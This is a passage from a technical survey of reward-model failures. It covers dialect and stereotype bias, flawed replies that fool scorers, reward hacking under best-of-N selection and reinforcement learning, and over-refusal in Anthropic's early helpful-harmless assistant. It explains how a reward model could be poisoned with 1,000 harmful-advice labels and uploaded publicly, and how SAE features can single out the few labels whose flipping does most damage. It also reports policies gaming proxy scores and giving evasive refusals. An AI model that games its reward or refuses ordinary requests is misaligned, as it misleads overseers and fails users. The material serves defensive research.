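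One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly scored the refusal above a reply containing a PIN when the prompt was in mainstream English, but reversed the ranking when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Dialect can therefore affect safety even when nobody would call either version of the text toxic.

The evidence that reward models give lower scores to African American Language itself is less consistent. On the converted text, every model scored the mainstream version of a reply higher, often by a large margin. Mire and colleagues also compared 2,365 texts that people had written in the dialect, mostly tweets, with human translations into mainstream English. Six models scored the translations significantly higher, nine scored the originals significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

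The discrepancy has two obvious explanations. Speakers had rated the converted spelling as only moderately natural (3 out of 5), so the models may have penalised awkward text. The human-written texts also had no prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model. The experiment shows that the conversion lowers scores and accuracy, but not how much of the effect comes from the dialect rather than the converter. Mire and colleagues also report that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English when the prompt is in African American Language.

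### Stereotypes that cancel out

An average over many groups can hide bias for and against stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 27 models through tests of safety, morality and bias, and analysed five strong reward models in depth. One test, StereoSet, gives a short context with a continuation that fits a stereotype and another that contradicts it. They report the results as log-odds, which the logistic function turns back into percentages. These are the figures for Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models:

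| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Contradicting reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Professions | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks almost perfectly neutral only because the model's tendency to favour stereotypes about gender and work offsets its tendency to disfavour those about race and religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider group, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the reverse of either.

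Another test, WinoGender, changes only the pronouns in a sentence about someone at work, so any difference in score must come from the pronoun. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in about 73% of pairs. ArmoRM was close to even and would have looked unbiased on this test alone, but on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes more strongly than any of the other four models.

The results of both tests depend on how the prompt is worded. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence more than halved Skywork-8B's log-odds in favour of male pronouns. With the original wording, InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, as if it penalised stereotypes more than irrelevance. With the instruction, it usually scored the coherent sentence higher, as the other four models did.

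The safety results are partly consistent with the bias results. The five models scored the safe reply above the unsafe one in 84% to 92% of 1,183 pairs. Four of them were least accurate on discrimination, one of five risk categories, with accuracy between 76% and 86%.

### Changing one thing and scoring again

Most features of a reply are harder to change cleanly than a pronoun. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs in which one reply is sound and the other has a flaw that might fool a reward model. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the sound replies. A language model then rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, such as invented authority, a missing step in the argument or agreement with whatever the user wants. Law students reviewed the results. The flawed replies were on average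 only 1% longer than the sound ones, so length can't explain much of the difference in scores. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test and covered general topics.

The team scored 967 of the pairs with eight open reward models. Overall, the models gave the sound reply the higher score in 68% to 84% of cases, but some fell below the 50% expected by chance when the rewrite removed appropriate caveats from professional advice. On those pairs, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the sound reply higher only 21% of the time, and another with 8 billion did so 40% of the time.

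Askell and colleagues define harmlessness to include care with consequential advice, so deleting the caveats can make a reply more harmful without adding rude language. The matched pairs are also better causal evidence than a correlation. If a model scores the version without caveats higher, the rewrite raised the score, although a language model doing the rewriting may also have changed the tone.

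Liu and colleagues then intervened on the calculation itself. These reward models calculate the score as $w^\top h$, where $w$, called the reward head, is a fixed list of weights applied to the internal representation $h$. For each type of flaw, they took the pairs that had fooled the model and averaged the change in $h$ from the sound reply to the flawed one. Scaling this average to length 1 gives a direction $v$. With a single direction, the edited head is

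$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,(w^\top v)\,v \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\text{new}}^\top v = (1-\alpha)\,w^\top v$$

The product $w^\top v$ is how much the score rises when the representation moves one unit along $v$. If it is 2, then $\alpha = 1$ reduces it to 0 and $\alpha = 1.25$ makes it −0.5. The team chose $\alpha$ on separate validation pairs, and its values for the eight models were between 1.10 and 2.50. Because every value is above 1, the edited models penalise movement in the directions that the original models rewarded.

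Some improvement on the pairs used to find $v$ follows from the algebra, so the evidence comes from held-out pairs with the same types of flaw. On those, the edit raised accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with about 7 for the better of two fine-tuning methods, which shows that these directions affect the score in new cases. But the directions don't represent only flaws, since the edit also lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model with the caveat problem from 36% to 29% on hard mathematics questions from another benchmark.

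Without such tests, explanations of a reward model's choices can be convincing but wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o suggest which behaviours had earned one reply a higher score than another. They then added each behaviour to the losing reply, removed it from the winning one, and scored both again. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations correctly predicted both score changes. The best of the smaller models they trained on this feedback reached 48%. Clumsy rewriting may explain some failures, but anyone who reads high- and low-scoring replies and guesses at the reason should expect to be wrong quite often.

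### Looking for safety inside the model

The internal representation $h$ consists of thousands of numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split such a representation into more readable parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each representation by adding up only a few of them. This limit encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing.

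Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied this to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, with at most 64 active at a time. To find the ones related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all the chosen replies ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected replies ($h_i^-$) and computed

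$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative values were to safety, based on examples of text that activated them. The team kept 32 features that got the top rating.

This step finds correlations, so a feature can be more active in chosen replies without influencing the score. GPT-4o's description of a feature may also be wrong. It described the top-ranked feature as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, which would suggest a negative value. The feature's value was actually +0.59, which means it was at least 3.9 times as active in the chosen replies as in the rejected ones. It may respond to discussion of harm, which would include refusals that name the harm they are declining to assist.

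Shi and colleagues then used the features to edit the training data. They gave each preference pair a safety score, which is high when features associated with safe replies are more active in the chosen reply and features associated with unsafe replies are more active in the rejected one. They trained new reward models on two kinds of altered data. Reversing the labels of a small number of the highest-scoring pairs substantially reduced accuracy on RewardBench's safety section but barely affected accuracy on its chat section. Removing a small number of the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety accuracy.

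The retraining shows that the selected pairs influence what a reward model learns about safety. It doesn't show that the 32 features produce the safety part of the score, because the features served only to choose the pairs. To show that, a researcher would have to turn a feature up or down inside the trained model and see whether the score changes as expected. The method is as useful to an attacker as to a developer, since it identifies the few labels that do the most damage when reversed.

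### Scores with labels on them

Some reward models are designed to make their scores explainable. ArmoRM calculates 19 separate scores with names such as "helpfulness" and "safety", and a small network sets the weight of each score in the total based on the prompt. If the labels are accurate, a developer can check why a reply scored well, or use the safety score on its own.

Overall agreement with human choices on the HH dataset is a poor test of whether a score measures safety. Suppose a perfect safety score agrees with every human choice on the harmless part of the dataset and does no better than chance on the helpful part, where both replies are usually safe. Harmless pairs make up about 27% of the dataset, so the score would agree with people on $0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.5$, or about 64%, of all pairs. In practice it would agree less often, because many harmless pairs contain two bad replies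 or a doubtful label.

A test set that pairs one refusal with one harmful answer for each dangerous request would be too easy, because a reward model that only detects refusals would pass. A convincing test needs pairs that differ in safety and little else, including harmless answers to prompts that sound dangerous. Such pairs are scarce unless someone writes them on purpose, because good replies tend to be good in several ways at once.

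Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on HH and gave them four measurements alongside the text: the reply's length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and the reply's similarity to the prompt. The best AUC rose from just under 0.74 to 0.84. Individual measurements had weak effects, and combinations mattered more. This fits the earlier finding that toxicity explains few of the human choices in HH. But the improvement shows only that the measurements help predict those choices. The refusal indicator may help mainly because the workers so often had to choose between a harmful reply and a failure to answer.

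### Training a reward model to prefer harmful advice

In 2025, researchers found that language models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether reward models generalise this way. They took two strong open models, already trained on 26 million preference pairs, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 more, either all medical or all financial. Every pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice of similar length, with the harmful advice labelled as preferred.

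As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the politer one was preferred. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so that the reward models couldn't simply recognise the style of the training examples. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful reply higher.

| Test pairs | Original | Politeness control | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
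|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial advice | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight kinds of advice | 0% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| Open-ended questions | under 1% | under 1% | 17% | 37% |

The paper also gives a slightly lower overall figure of 95.5% for the financial version on advice. By either figure, a thousand bad labels in one field reversed the model's judgement of advice in nearly every other field. The control used the same number of examples and the same settings, so the content of the labels caused most of the reversal. The politeness training still cut the average gap between sound and harmful replies from 37 points to 3, and raised the model's error rate in medicine from zero to more than a fifth of the pairs.

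The effect spread much less to the open-ended questions. The financial version scored the harmful reply higher in 90% of pairs about a troubled marriage and 68% of those about making money quickly, but in only 18% of pairs about what to do as ruler of the world and 3% of those about historical figures. Scores changed most on the questions that were most like requests for advice. The model seems to have learned to score bad advice above good advice, which goes well beyond the thousand medical or financial examples it was trained on but is narrower than favoring harmful replies in general.

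Puri and Prakash also fine-tuned the underlying language models on the same pairs. After DPO, the Llama model assigned a higher probability to the harmful reply in 67% to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable, though comparing probabilities is not quite the same test as comparing reward scores. A model that prefers harmful replies in ready-made pairs may also never write such replies itself. An automated judge found none of the DPO-trained models' 800 answers to the open-ended questions misaligned. Likewise, the reward model results show which replies the model would reward, but not what a policy trained on it would say.

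Inside the Llama-based reward model, the representations of sound and harmful replies had become much more alike. The angle between them fell from 28° to about 4°. It would be easy to take this for the cause of the reversal, but the same thing happened in the politeness control, which still scored sound advice higher 90% of the time. The harmful training alone also moved the harmful replies closer than the sound ones to the direction of the reward head. That change does accompany the reversal, but it may not explain very much. The score is

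$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the reply's representation $h$ and the reward head $w$. If the lengths stay about the same, a higher score for harmful replies has to appear as a smaller angle, so the rotation is largely another description of the reversed preference.

Developers often download reward models from public websites, and someone could upload one altered in this way. The two altered Llama-based models lost only about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, and still scored above the unaltered Qwen-based one. Safety accuracy fell from 96% to 90% for the financial version and to 85% for the medical one, but a developer might attribute those drops to ordinary variation between models. Testing a model on a few dozen pairs of sound and harmful advice would reveal the problem, since the original scored the sound reply higher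 in all 799 test pairs.

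## Choosing outputs and training data by score

A flawed score can do harm even if nobody trains a policy on it. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring of N replies without training the policy, so the policy can't learn new ways to raise the score. But any policy occasionally writes odd replies, and with enough samples, best-of-N sampling will select odd ones that score too high.

### How far selection can move the output

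Let $u$ be the share of a policy's replies to a prompt that score below a given reply. For a single random reply, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N replies falls below some value $v$ only if all N do, which has probability $v^N$. Differentiating gives a density of $Nu^{N-1}$, which is also the density used by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The KL divergence from the original policy is the average log of this density:

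$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The second step follows because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of N replies. The formula is exact if no two replies have the same score, and an upper bound if some do. It gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256.

The density is never above N, so selection can make a reply at most N times as likely as before. Fine-tuning has no such limit. If a policy writes a particular harmful reply once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. But a factor of 16 or 256 can be more than enough to make an uncommon failure common.

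### A good scorer and an uncommon bad reply

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible replies. The example illustrates fine-tuning but applies equally well to best-of-N. The target is acceptability, the probability that a reply is acceptable.

| Reply | Chance per sample | Acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
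| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that the poor reply has a lot of. It is an excellent scorer by ordinary tests. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability across the policy's replies, and when two samples differ, it ranks the better one higher 92% of the time. The reward model trained on HH was 69% accurate on held-out comparisons.

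Best-of-N returns the poor reply if it appears even once among the samples, which has probability $1-0.98^N$. It returns the fair reply only if all N samples are fair, with probability $0.49^N$, and the good reply otherwise. At N = 4 these probabilities are 0.0776, 0.0576 and 0.8647, so the expected acceptability is

$$0.8647\times0.9+0.0576\times0.6+0.0776\times0.4=0.844$$

The same calculation gives the other rows:

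| N | Good | Fair | Poor | Average proxy score | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 18.3% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 13.3% | about 0% | 86.7% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The first few samples help because they make it likely that at least one is good. After that, extra samples mostly make the poor reply more likely to appear. Acceptability peaks at N = 4, and from N = 19 the system does worse than it would with no selection. The average proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the system was steadily improving.

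Gans generally favours applying preferences at deployment over building them into the policy, because objectives change and a developer can replace a scorer without retraining. Best-of-N does have this advantage. But the proof compares a fine-tuned policy with an idealised system that always selects by the true objective. As the example shows, a system that selects by a flawed proxy can fail in the same way as fine-tuning.

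### Finding the point where selection starts to hurt

Khalaf and colleagues describe four curves that the true reward can follow as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak of the rise-then-fall curve the hacking threshold. In the three-reply example, the threshold is N = 4.

Their theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose a scorer's ranking has bad replies in the bottom half, good ones in the next 40%, bad ones in the next 9.9% and good ones again in the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-N returns a good reply rises from 40% at N = 1 to 60% at N = 4, falls to 5% at N = 50 and rises again to 99% at N = 5,000. The four curves are the only possibilities if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Many real scorers may meet that condition, but a developer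 who finds one peak can't be sure it is the only one.

Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of replies that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles $u$, weights each reply by the best-of-N density, and solves for the N at which the average true reward stops rising:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

Here $r_t(u)$ is the true reward of a reply at percentile $u$. For the three-reply example, the solution is about 4.4, which rounds to 4. The developer can calculate the weights for any N, so they don't need to run best-of-N at every setting.

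HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N replies with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice almost uniform, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-N. In one test, the proxy matched the true reward except among the top 5% of replies, where higher proxy scores meant lower true rewards. When N was about 50 or more, the tuned soft version had a true reward roughly 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N.

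In a more realistic test, the team trained small proxy reward models on preferences generated by a "gold" reward model, in some runs with 25% label noise. Tuning found the peak in cases that had one, and the best setting was no selection when the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout. These experiments used general-purpose rewards, so they don't show how early a toxicity or harmlessness score would peak.

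Getting the true scores is the hard part. At N = 100, half of the weight falls on the top 0.7% of replies, and a random sample of 1,000 human-rated replies would contain only about seven of them, so a developer would have to deliberately get people to rate many high-scoring replies. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model instead, but N is then tuned to that model's errors.

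### Why rare, large errors are worse

The point at which selection becomes harmful depends more on a scorer's largest errors than on its average error. Suppose safe replies deserve one point more than unsafe ones, and the scorer adds a random error to each reply's score. The table shows the probability that a safe reply scores above a given level, divided by the same probability for an unsafe reply. A larger N raises the score a reply needs to be chosen, so lower rows of the table apply.

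| Score above | Bell-shaped error | Heavy-tailed error | Bell-shaped error, twice as wide for unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 43 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 1.2 | about 0 |

The bell-shaped error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Large errors become rare so quickly that a one-point advantage matters more and more. With the heavy-tailed error, the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. An error above 10 isn't much rarer than one above 9, so the advantage hardly matters. The selected reply is mostly the one with the largest error, and selection does little better than choosing at random. In the last column, the largest errors mostly belong to unsafe replies, so selection strongly favours them.

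*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises mathematical work that separates roughly these cases, calling them benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether the error or the true goal has the heavier tail, though the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need to limit optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

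The argument is weaker for best-of-N, because the developer chooses N and can have people rate the winning replies before release. But a good result at N = 16 doesn't guarantee one at N = 1,000.

### When a reward model picks from what a filter let through

An obvious precaution is to remove unsafe replies first and let the reward model choose among the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested this arrangement:

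1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 replies to each of 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests.
2. Llama Guard 3 estimated the probability that each reply was unsafe, and the system discarded any reply above 5%.
3. Beaver, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored the remaining replies, and the system returned the highest. If no reply passed the filter, it gave no answer.
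4. A separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections, judged whether the winner was safe.

The team calls it safety hacking when the winner has passed the filter but is actually unsafe. They tested values of N from 1 to 256 and repeated the experiment with a different reward model (Skywork) and a different filter (ShieldGemma). The rates below exclude cases in which no reply passed the filter.

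| Filter and reward model | Unsafe winners, N = 1 | Unsafe winners, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

At N = 1 there is no choice to make, so 9.1% is the filter's own failure rate. That is already high, since at most 5% of the replies Llama Guard accepted would be unsafe if its probabilities were accurate. Either its probabilities of harm are too low for replies to these prompts, or its definition of harm differs from the HarmBench classifier's.

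The system can choose an unsafe reply either because no safe reply passed the filter or because the unsafe one outscored every safe reply that passed. At N = 1, all failures happen because no safe reply passed. At N = 256 with Beaver, a safe reply is almost always available, so the lack of one accounts for only 1.6 percentage points of the failure rate. In the other 11.7 points, a safe reply was available, but Beaver scored an unsafe one higher.

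Unsafe replies that the filter misses stay in the pool, and the more replies are sampled, the more likely it is that one of these gets a very high reward. With Beaver, unsafe replies that had passed the filter were more likely than safe ones to score near the top. The paper doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that a filter removes the blatant cases and leaves replies like the polite advice to make a false police report, which a reward model may well score above a refusal.

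The comparison with Skywork is good evidence that the ranking causes the increase, because the candidate replies, filter decisions and safety labels were identical. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe replies, so more candidates helped. Failures in which an unsafe reply outscored a safe one fell from 11.7 points to 5.3, while failures due to a lack of safe replies stayed at 1.6 points.

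The ShieldGemma result is weaker, with an increase of only 2.7 points and standard errors of about 1 point at N = 1 and 1.3 at N = 256. But the pattern is the same, and when both safe and unsafe replies were available at N = 256, the system chose an unsafe one 35% of the time. The system also failed to answer 14% of requests at N = 1 but only 1% at N = 256. The share of all requests, including unanswered ones, that got an unsafe reply rose from about 10% to nearly 15%.

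The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, so these rates are estimates. As a further check, the team had GPT-5 mini score the winners chosen with Llama Guard and Beaver, using a rubric that penalises both unsafe and useless replies. GPT-5 mini's scores fell as N grew, while Beaver's rose.

The rates could in principle be much higher. Suppose 1% of a policy's replies are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe reply. Best-of-N then returns one of them at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500, even though the filter's average accuracy might be very high.

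In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of replies were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe replies and 1.0 for the unsafe replies that passed. The selected reply was unsafe 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% of the time at N = 8,192. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for both groups, the rate fell to zero by N = 32. A large N was therefore harmful only because the reward model made larger errors on the unsafe replies that passed.

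Their remedy limits how strongly the reward can favour any one reply. It clips the scores to a fixed range of width $R$, then picks at random among the accepted replies, with more weight on higher scores. No reply can get more than $1+R/\beta$ times the weight it would have in a uniform choice, where the developer sets $\beta$. If a share $\kappa$ of the accepted replies is unsafe, the chance of returning one is at most

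$$\kappa+\sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

The limit doesn't depend on N. In the simulation, where $\kappa$ was 2.5%, $R$ was 4 and $\beta$ was 1, the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, far below the 34% limit given by the formula. With Skywork at N = 256, the method did worse than simply taking the highest-scoring reply, returning unsafe replies 8.7% of the time instead of 6.8%. If a reward model ranks safe replies at the top, limiting its influence gives up some of the benefit.

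### Penalising unfamiliar replies

Limiting the reward's influence treats every high score with the same suspicion. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalise replies that look unfamiliar, on the assumption that a reward model is least reliable there. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a reply, using replies that the policy typically writes. Its predictions should be close for typical replies and poor for strange ones. The system then selects by

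$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

where $T$ is the actual representation, $P$ is the network's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This is a pessimistic rule because it assumes that an unfamiliar reply is worse than its score.

Training the extra network requires prompts and model-written replies, but no human labels. At selection time, calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as calculating the reward, though the two can run in parallel. The team tested the rule on mathematics and reasoning questions, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. The table gives the peak accuracy over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

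| Test | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, even though the team had trained the small network only on GSM8K, but the combined rule still lost 7.5 points on BBH-Hard. On the two tests outside the network's training data, picking the most familiar reply without using the reward model worked best, so the reward model apparently made the choices worse overall on those tests.

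These results may not carry over to safety, because how familiar a reply is doesn't determine whether it is safe. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, 9.1% of the accepted replies were unsafe before any selection, so many of the unsafe replies that the filter missed were probably ordinary for that model. A penalty on unusual replies would do little about those. If a policy usually complies with a harmful request, the penalty could even favour complying over a rare refusal.

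### Building training pairs from toxicity scores

Developers can also use scores to select training data. The scorer's errors then affect the policy's weights, even if the training does not use the scorer.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) uses a toxicity score instead of human judgments to build preference data. Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. For each comment, the reply with the lowest toxicity score became the chosen reply and the one with the highest became the rejected reply. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

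The study compared two kinds of scorer: a toxicity classifier from the Detoxify project, which reads the text, and probes, which are simple logistic regressions on the model's internal activations as it writes. Each probe was trained on 500 replies labelled by the same classifier. Probes are interesting mainly for properties that are hard to detect in the text alone, such as dishonesty, and toxicity was a convenient test case.

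The researchers also checked whether probes could still detect toxicity after training. They used two probes that had not been used to build the pairs and two new ones trained on the finished model. The table gives detection as AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Pairs built by | Toxic replies after training | Detection, held-out probes | Detection, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
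| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic, so all three versions cut the rate by roughly half or close to it. All three predicted Wikipedia text about equally well. The differences between the versions are less certain, because the test used 100 prompts and a single training run, so 11% and 14% are three replies apart. The classifier that judged the results had also built the first set of pairs and labelled the data for the probes.

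Training on the classifier's pairs made toxicity harder to detect internally, while training on the probes' pairs mostly preserved the signal. This is surprising, because one might expect training against a probe to teach a model to hide toxicity from it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model trained on probe-based preferences has to keep the features the probe uses. That would be useful if it holds up, but one run isn't enough to confirm it.

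Choosing the lowest and highest of five scores always produces a pair, even if all five replies are harmless. If each reply had a 23% chance of being toxic, regardless of the prompt, 27% of the pairs ($0.77^5$) would contain no toxic reply. The share would be higher if the risk varied between prompts around the same average. DPO doesn't use the size of the score difference, so a pair scoring 0.01 and 0.03 counts as much as one scoring 0.01 and 0.95. In the closer pair, the label may depend only on whether a reply contains the word "gay". A developer can reduce this problem by dropping pairs with similar scores.

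### Filtering the text a model learns from

Toxicity filtering of pretraining data applies a score cutoff instead of picking the best score, which makes it less prone to amplifying the scorer's errors. If a filter keeps a share $q$ of the documents, the KL divergence between the kept documents and the full collection is $-\ln q$, and no kept document becomes more than $1/q$ times as common. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tested kept 22%, which gives a KL divergence of 1.5, about the same as best-of-11, and makes each kept document at most about 4.5 times as common. Such a filter keeps the toxic documents that the scorer misses but, unlike best-of-N, doesn't favor those with the best scores.

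The main problem with filtering is that it also removes harmless text. Suppose 1% of a million documents are toxic, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Filtering removes 9,000 toxic documents and 49,500 harmless ones. The toxic share falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but 85% of the discarded documents are harmless. In the experiments by Welbl and colleagues, the false alarms were evidently spread unevenly across subjects, since the models trained on filtered data got worse at text by and about minorities. If false alarms were spread evenly, the loss might be minor.

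Some evidence suggests that training on toxic text makes a model more toxic. When Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned their model on toxic comments, the share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%. They also tried keeping the comments, so that the model could still learn the information in them, and adding a penalty whenever a probe detected toxicity in the model's activations. This lowered the rate only to 35%. Their dataset consisted entirely of toxic comments, which is far more extreme than ordinary pretraining data, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a typical filter would help.

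Welbl and colleagues found that filtering pretraining data greatly reduced toxicity, but they tested models that had no later preference training. An assistant goes through several more stages of training, which might remove the same behaviour with fewer side effects. Heavy filtering could also make a model less suitable for later use as a reward model, which has to recognise abuse to penalise it, but Welbl and colleagues didn't test this.

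## Reinforcement learning against the score

Best-of-N sampling can only choose among replies the policy already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so each batch of replies comes from a slightly different model. If the reward model overrates some kind of reply, every update makes that kind more common, and the next update starts from the new level. Suppose a reply has odds of one in a million and each update raises its odds by 10%. After 150 updates, the policy gives that reply more often than all others combined, whereas best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as likely.

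A policy learns only from replies it samples, but because neural networks generalise, training can also make very rare replies more likely. For example, if replies with one apology score well, replies with three apologies also become more likely. The reward model then scores text unlike anything the raters compared. If it scores that text too high, training moves the policy further in the same direction.

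### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Bai and colleagues' assistant is the founding case of reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on a mixture of their separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and used its score as the reward, at seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Training improved the models by most measures. The larger models did better on almost all of the standard language tests, though the smaller ones got worse. In a comparison without hostile prompts, crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The trained models also wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the researchers found it hard to tell whether the differences between groups had changed.

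"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that, for much of training, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Suppose a policy starts by giving each of two replies half the time, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. Moving to a 60/40 split in favor of that reply raises the average score by 0.1 and produces a KL divergence of 0.020. Moving to 70/30 raises the score by 0.2 from the start, twice as much, but produces a divergence of 0.082, about four times as much. For small changes, the gain in reward is proportional to the size of the change and the KL divergence is roughly proportional to its square, so the reward grows with the square root of the divergence.

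Reward model scores are only a proxy for human ratings. To check for over-optimisation without collecting new ratings, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one, which means the policy was exploiting errors particular to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

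The researchers acknowledge that the test can't detect an error that both reward models make. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers following the same instructions, so any mistake common to those workers would raise both scores. Crowdworkers also compared the policies at several points in training, which gave a more direct check. The policies improved, but not by the amount the reward model's scores predicted.

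### Evasive replies

Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The policy's scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the upper tail of the scores in the harmlessness data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range.

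Much of this behaviour follows from the labels. The red-teaming workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and "I can't answer that" is almost never the more harmful one. Even a reward model that predicted the workers' choices perfectly would give that reply a very high score, so a policy that learned to use it would be optimising the score correctly. The reply is also easy to learn, since the policy only has to recognise a hostile request.

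The researchers wanted a more ambitious model, a "hostage negotiator" that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. Their data had few examples of this, because the conversations continued from the worse reply and so rarely included a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. Asking workers to pick the better reply wasn't a simple fix, because in early versions of the task some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply, and they often recorded the wrong one.

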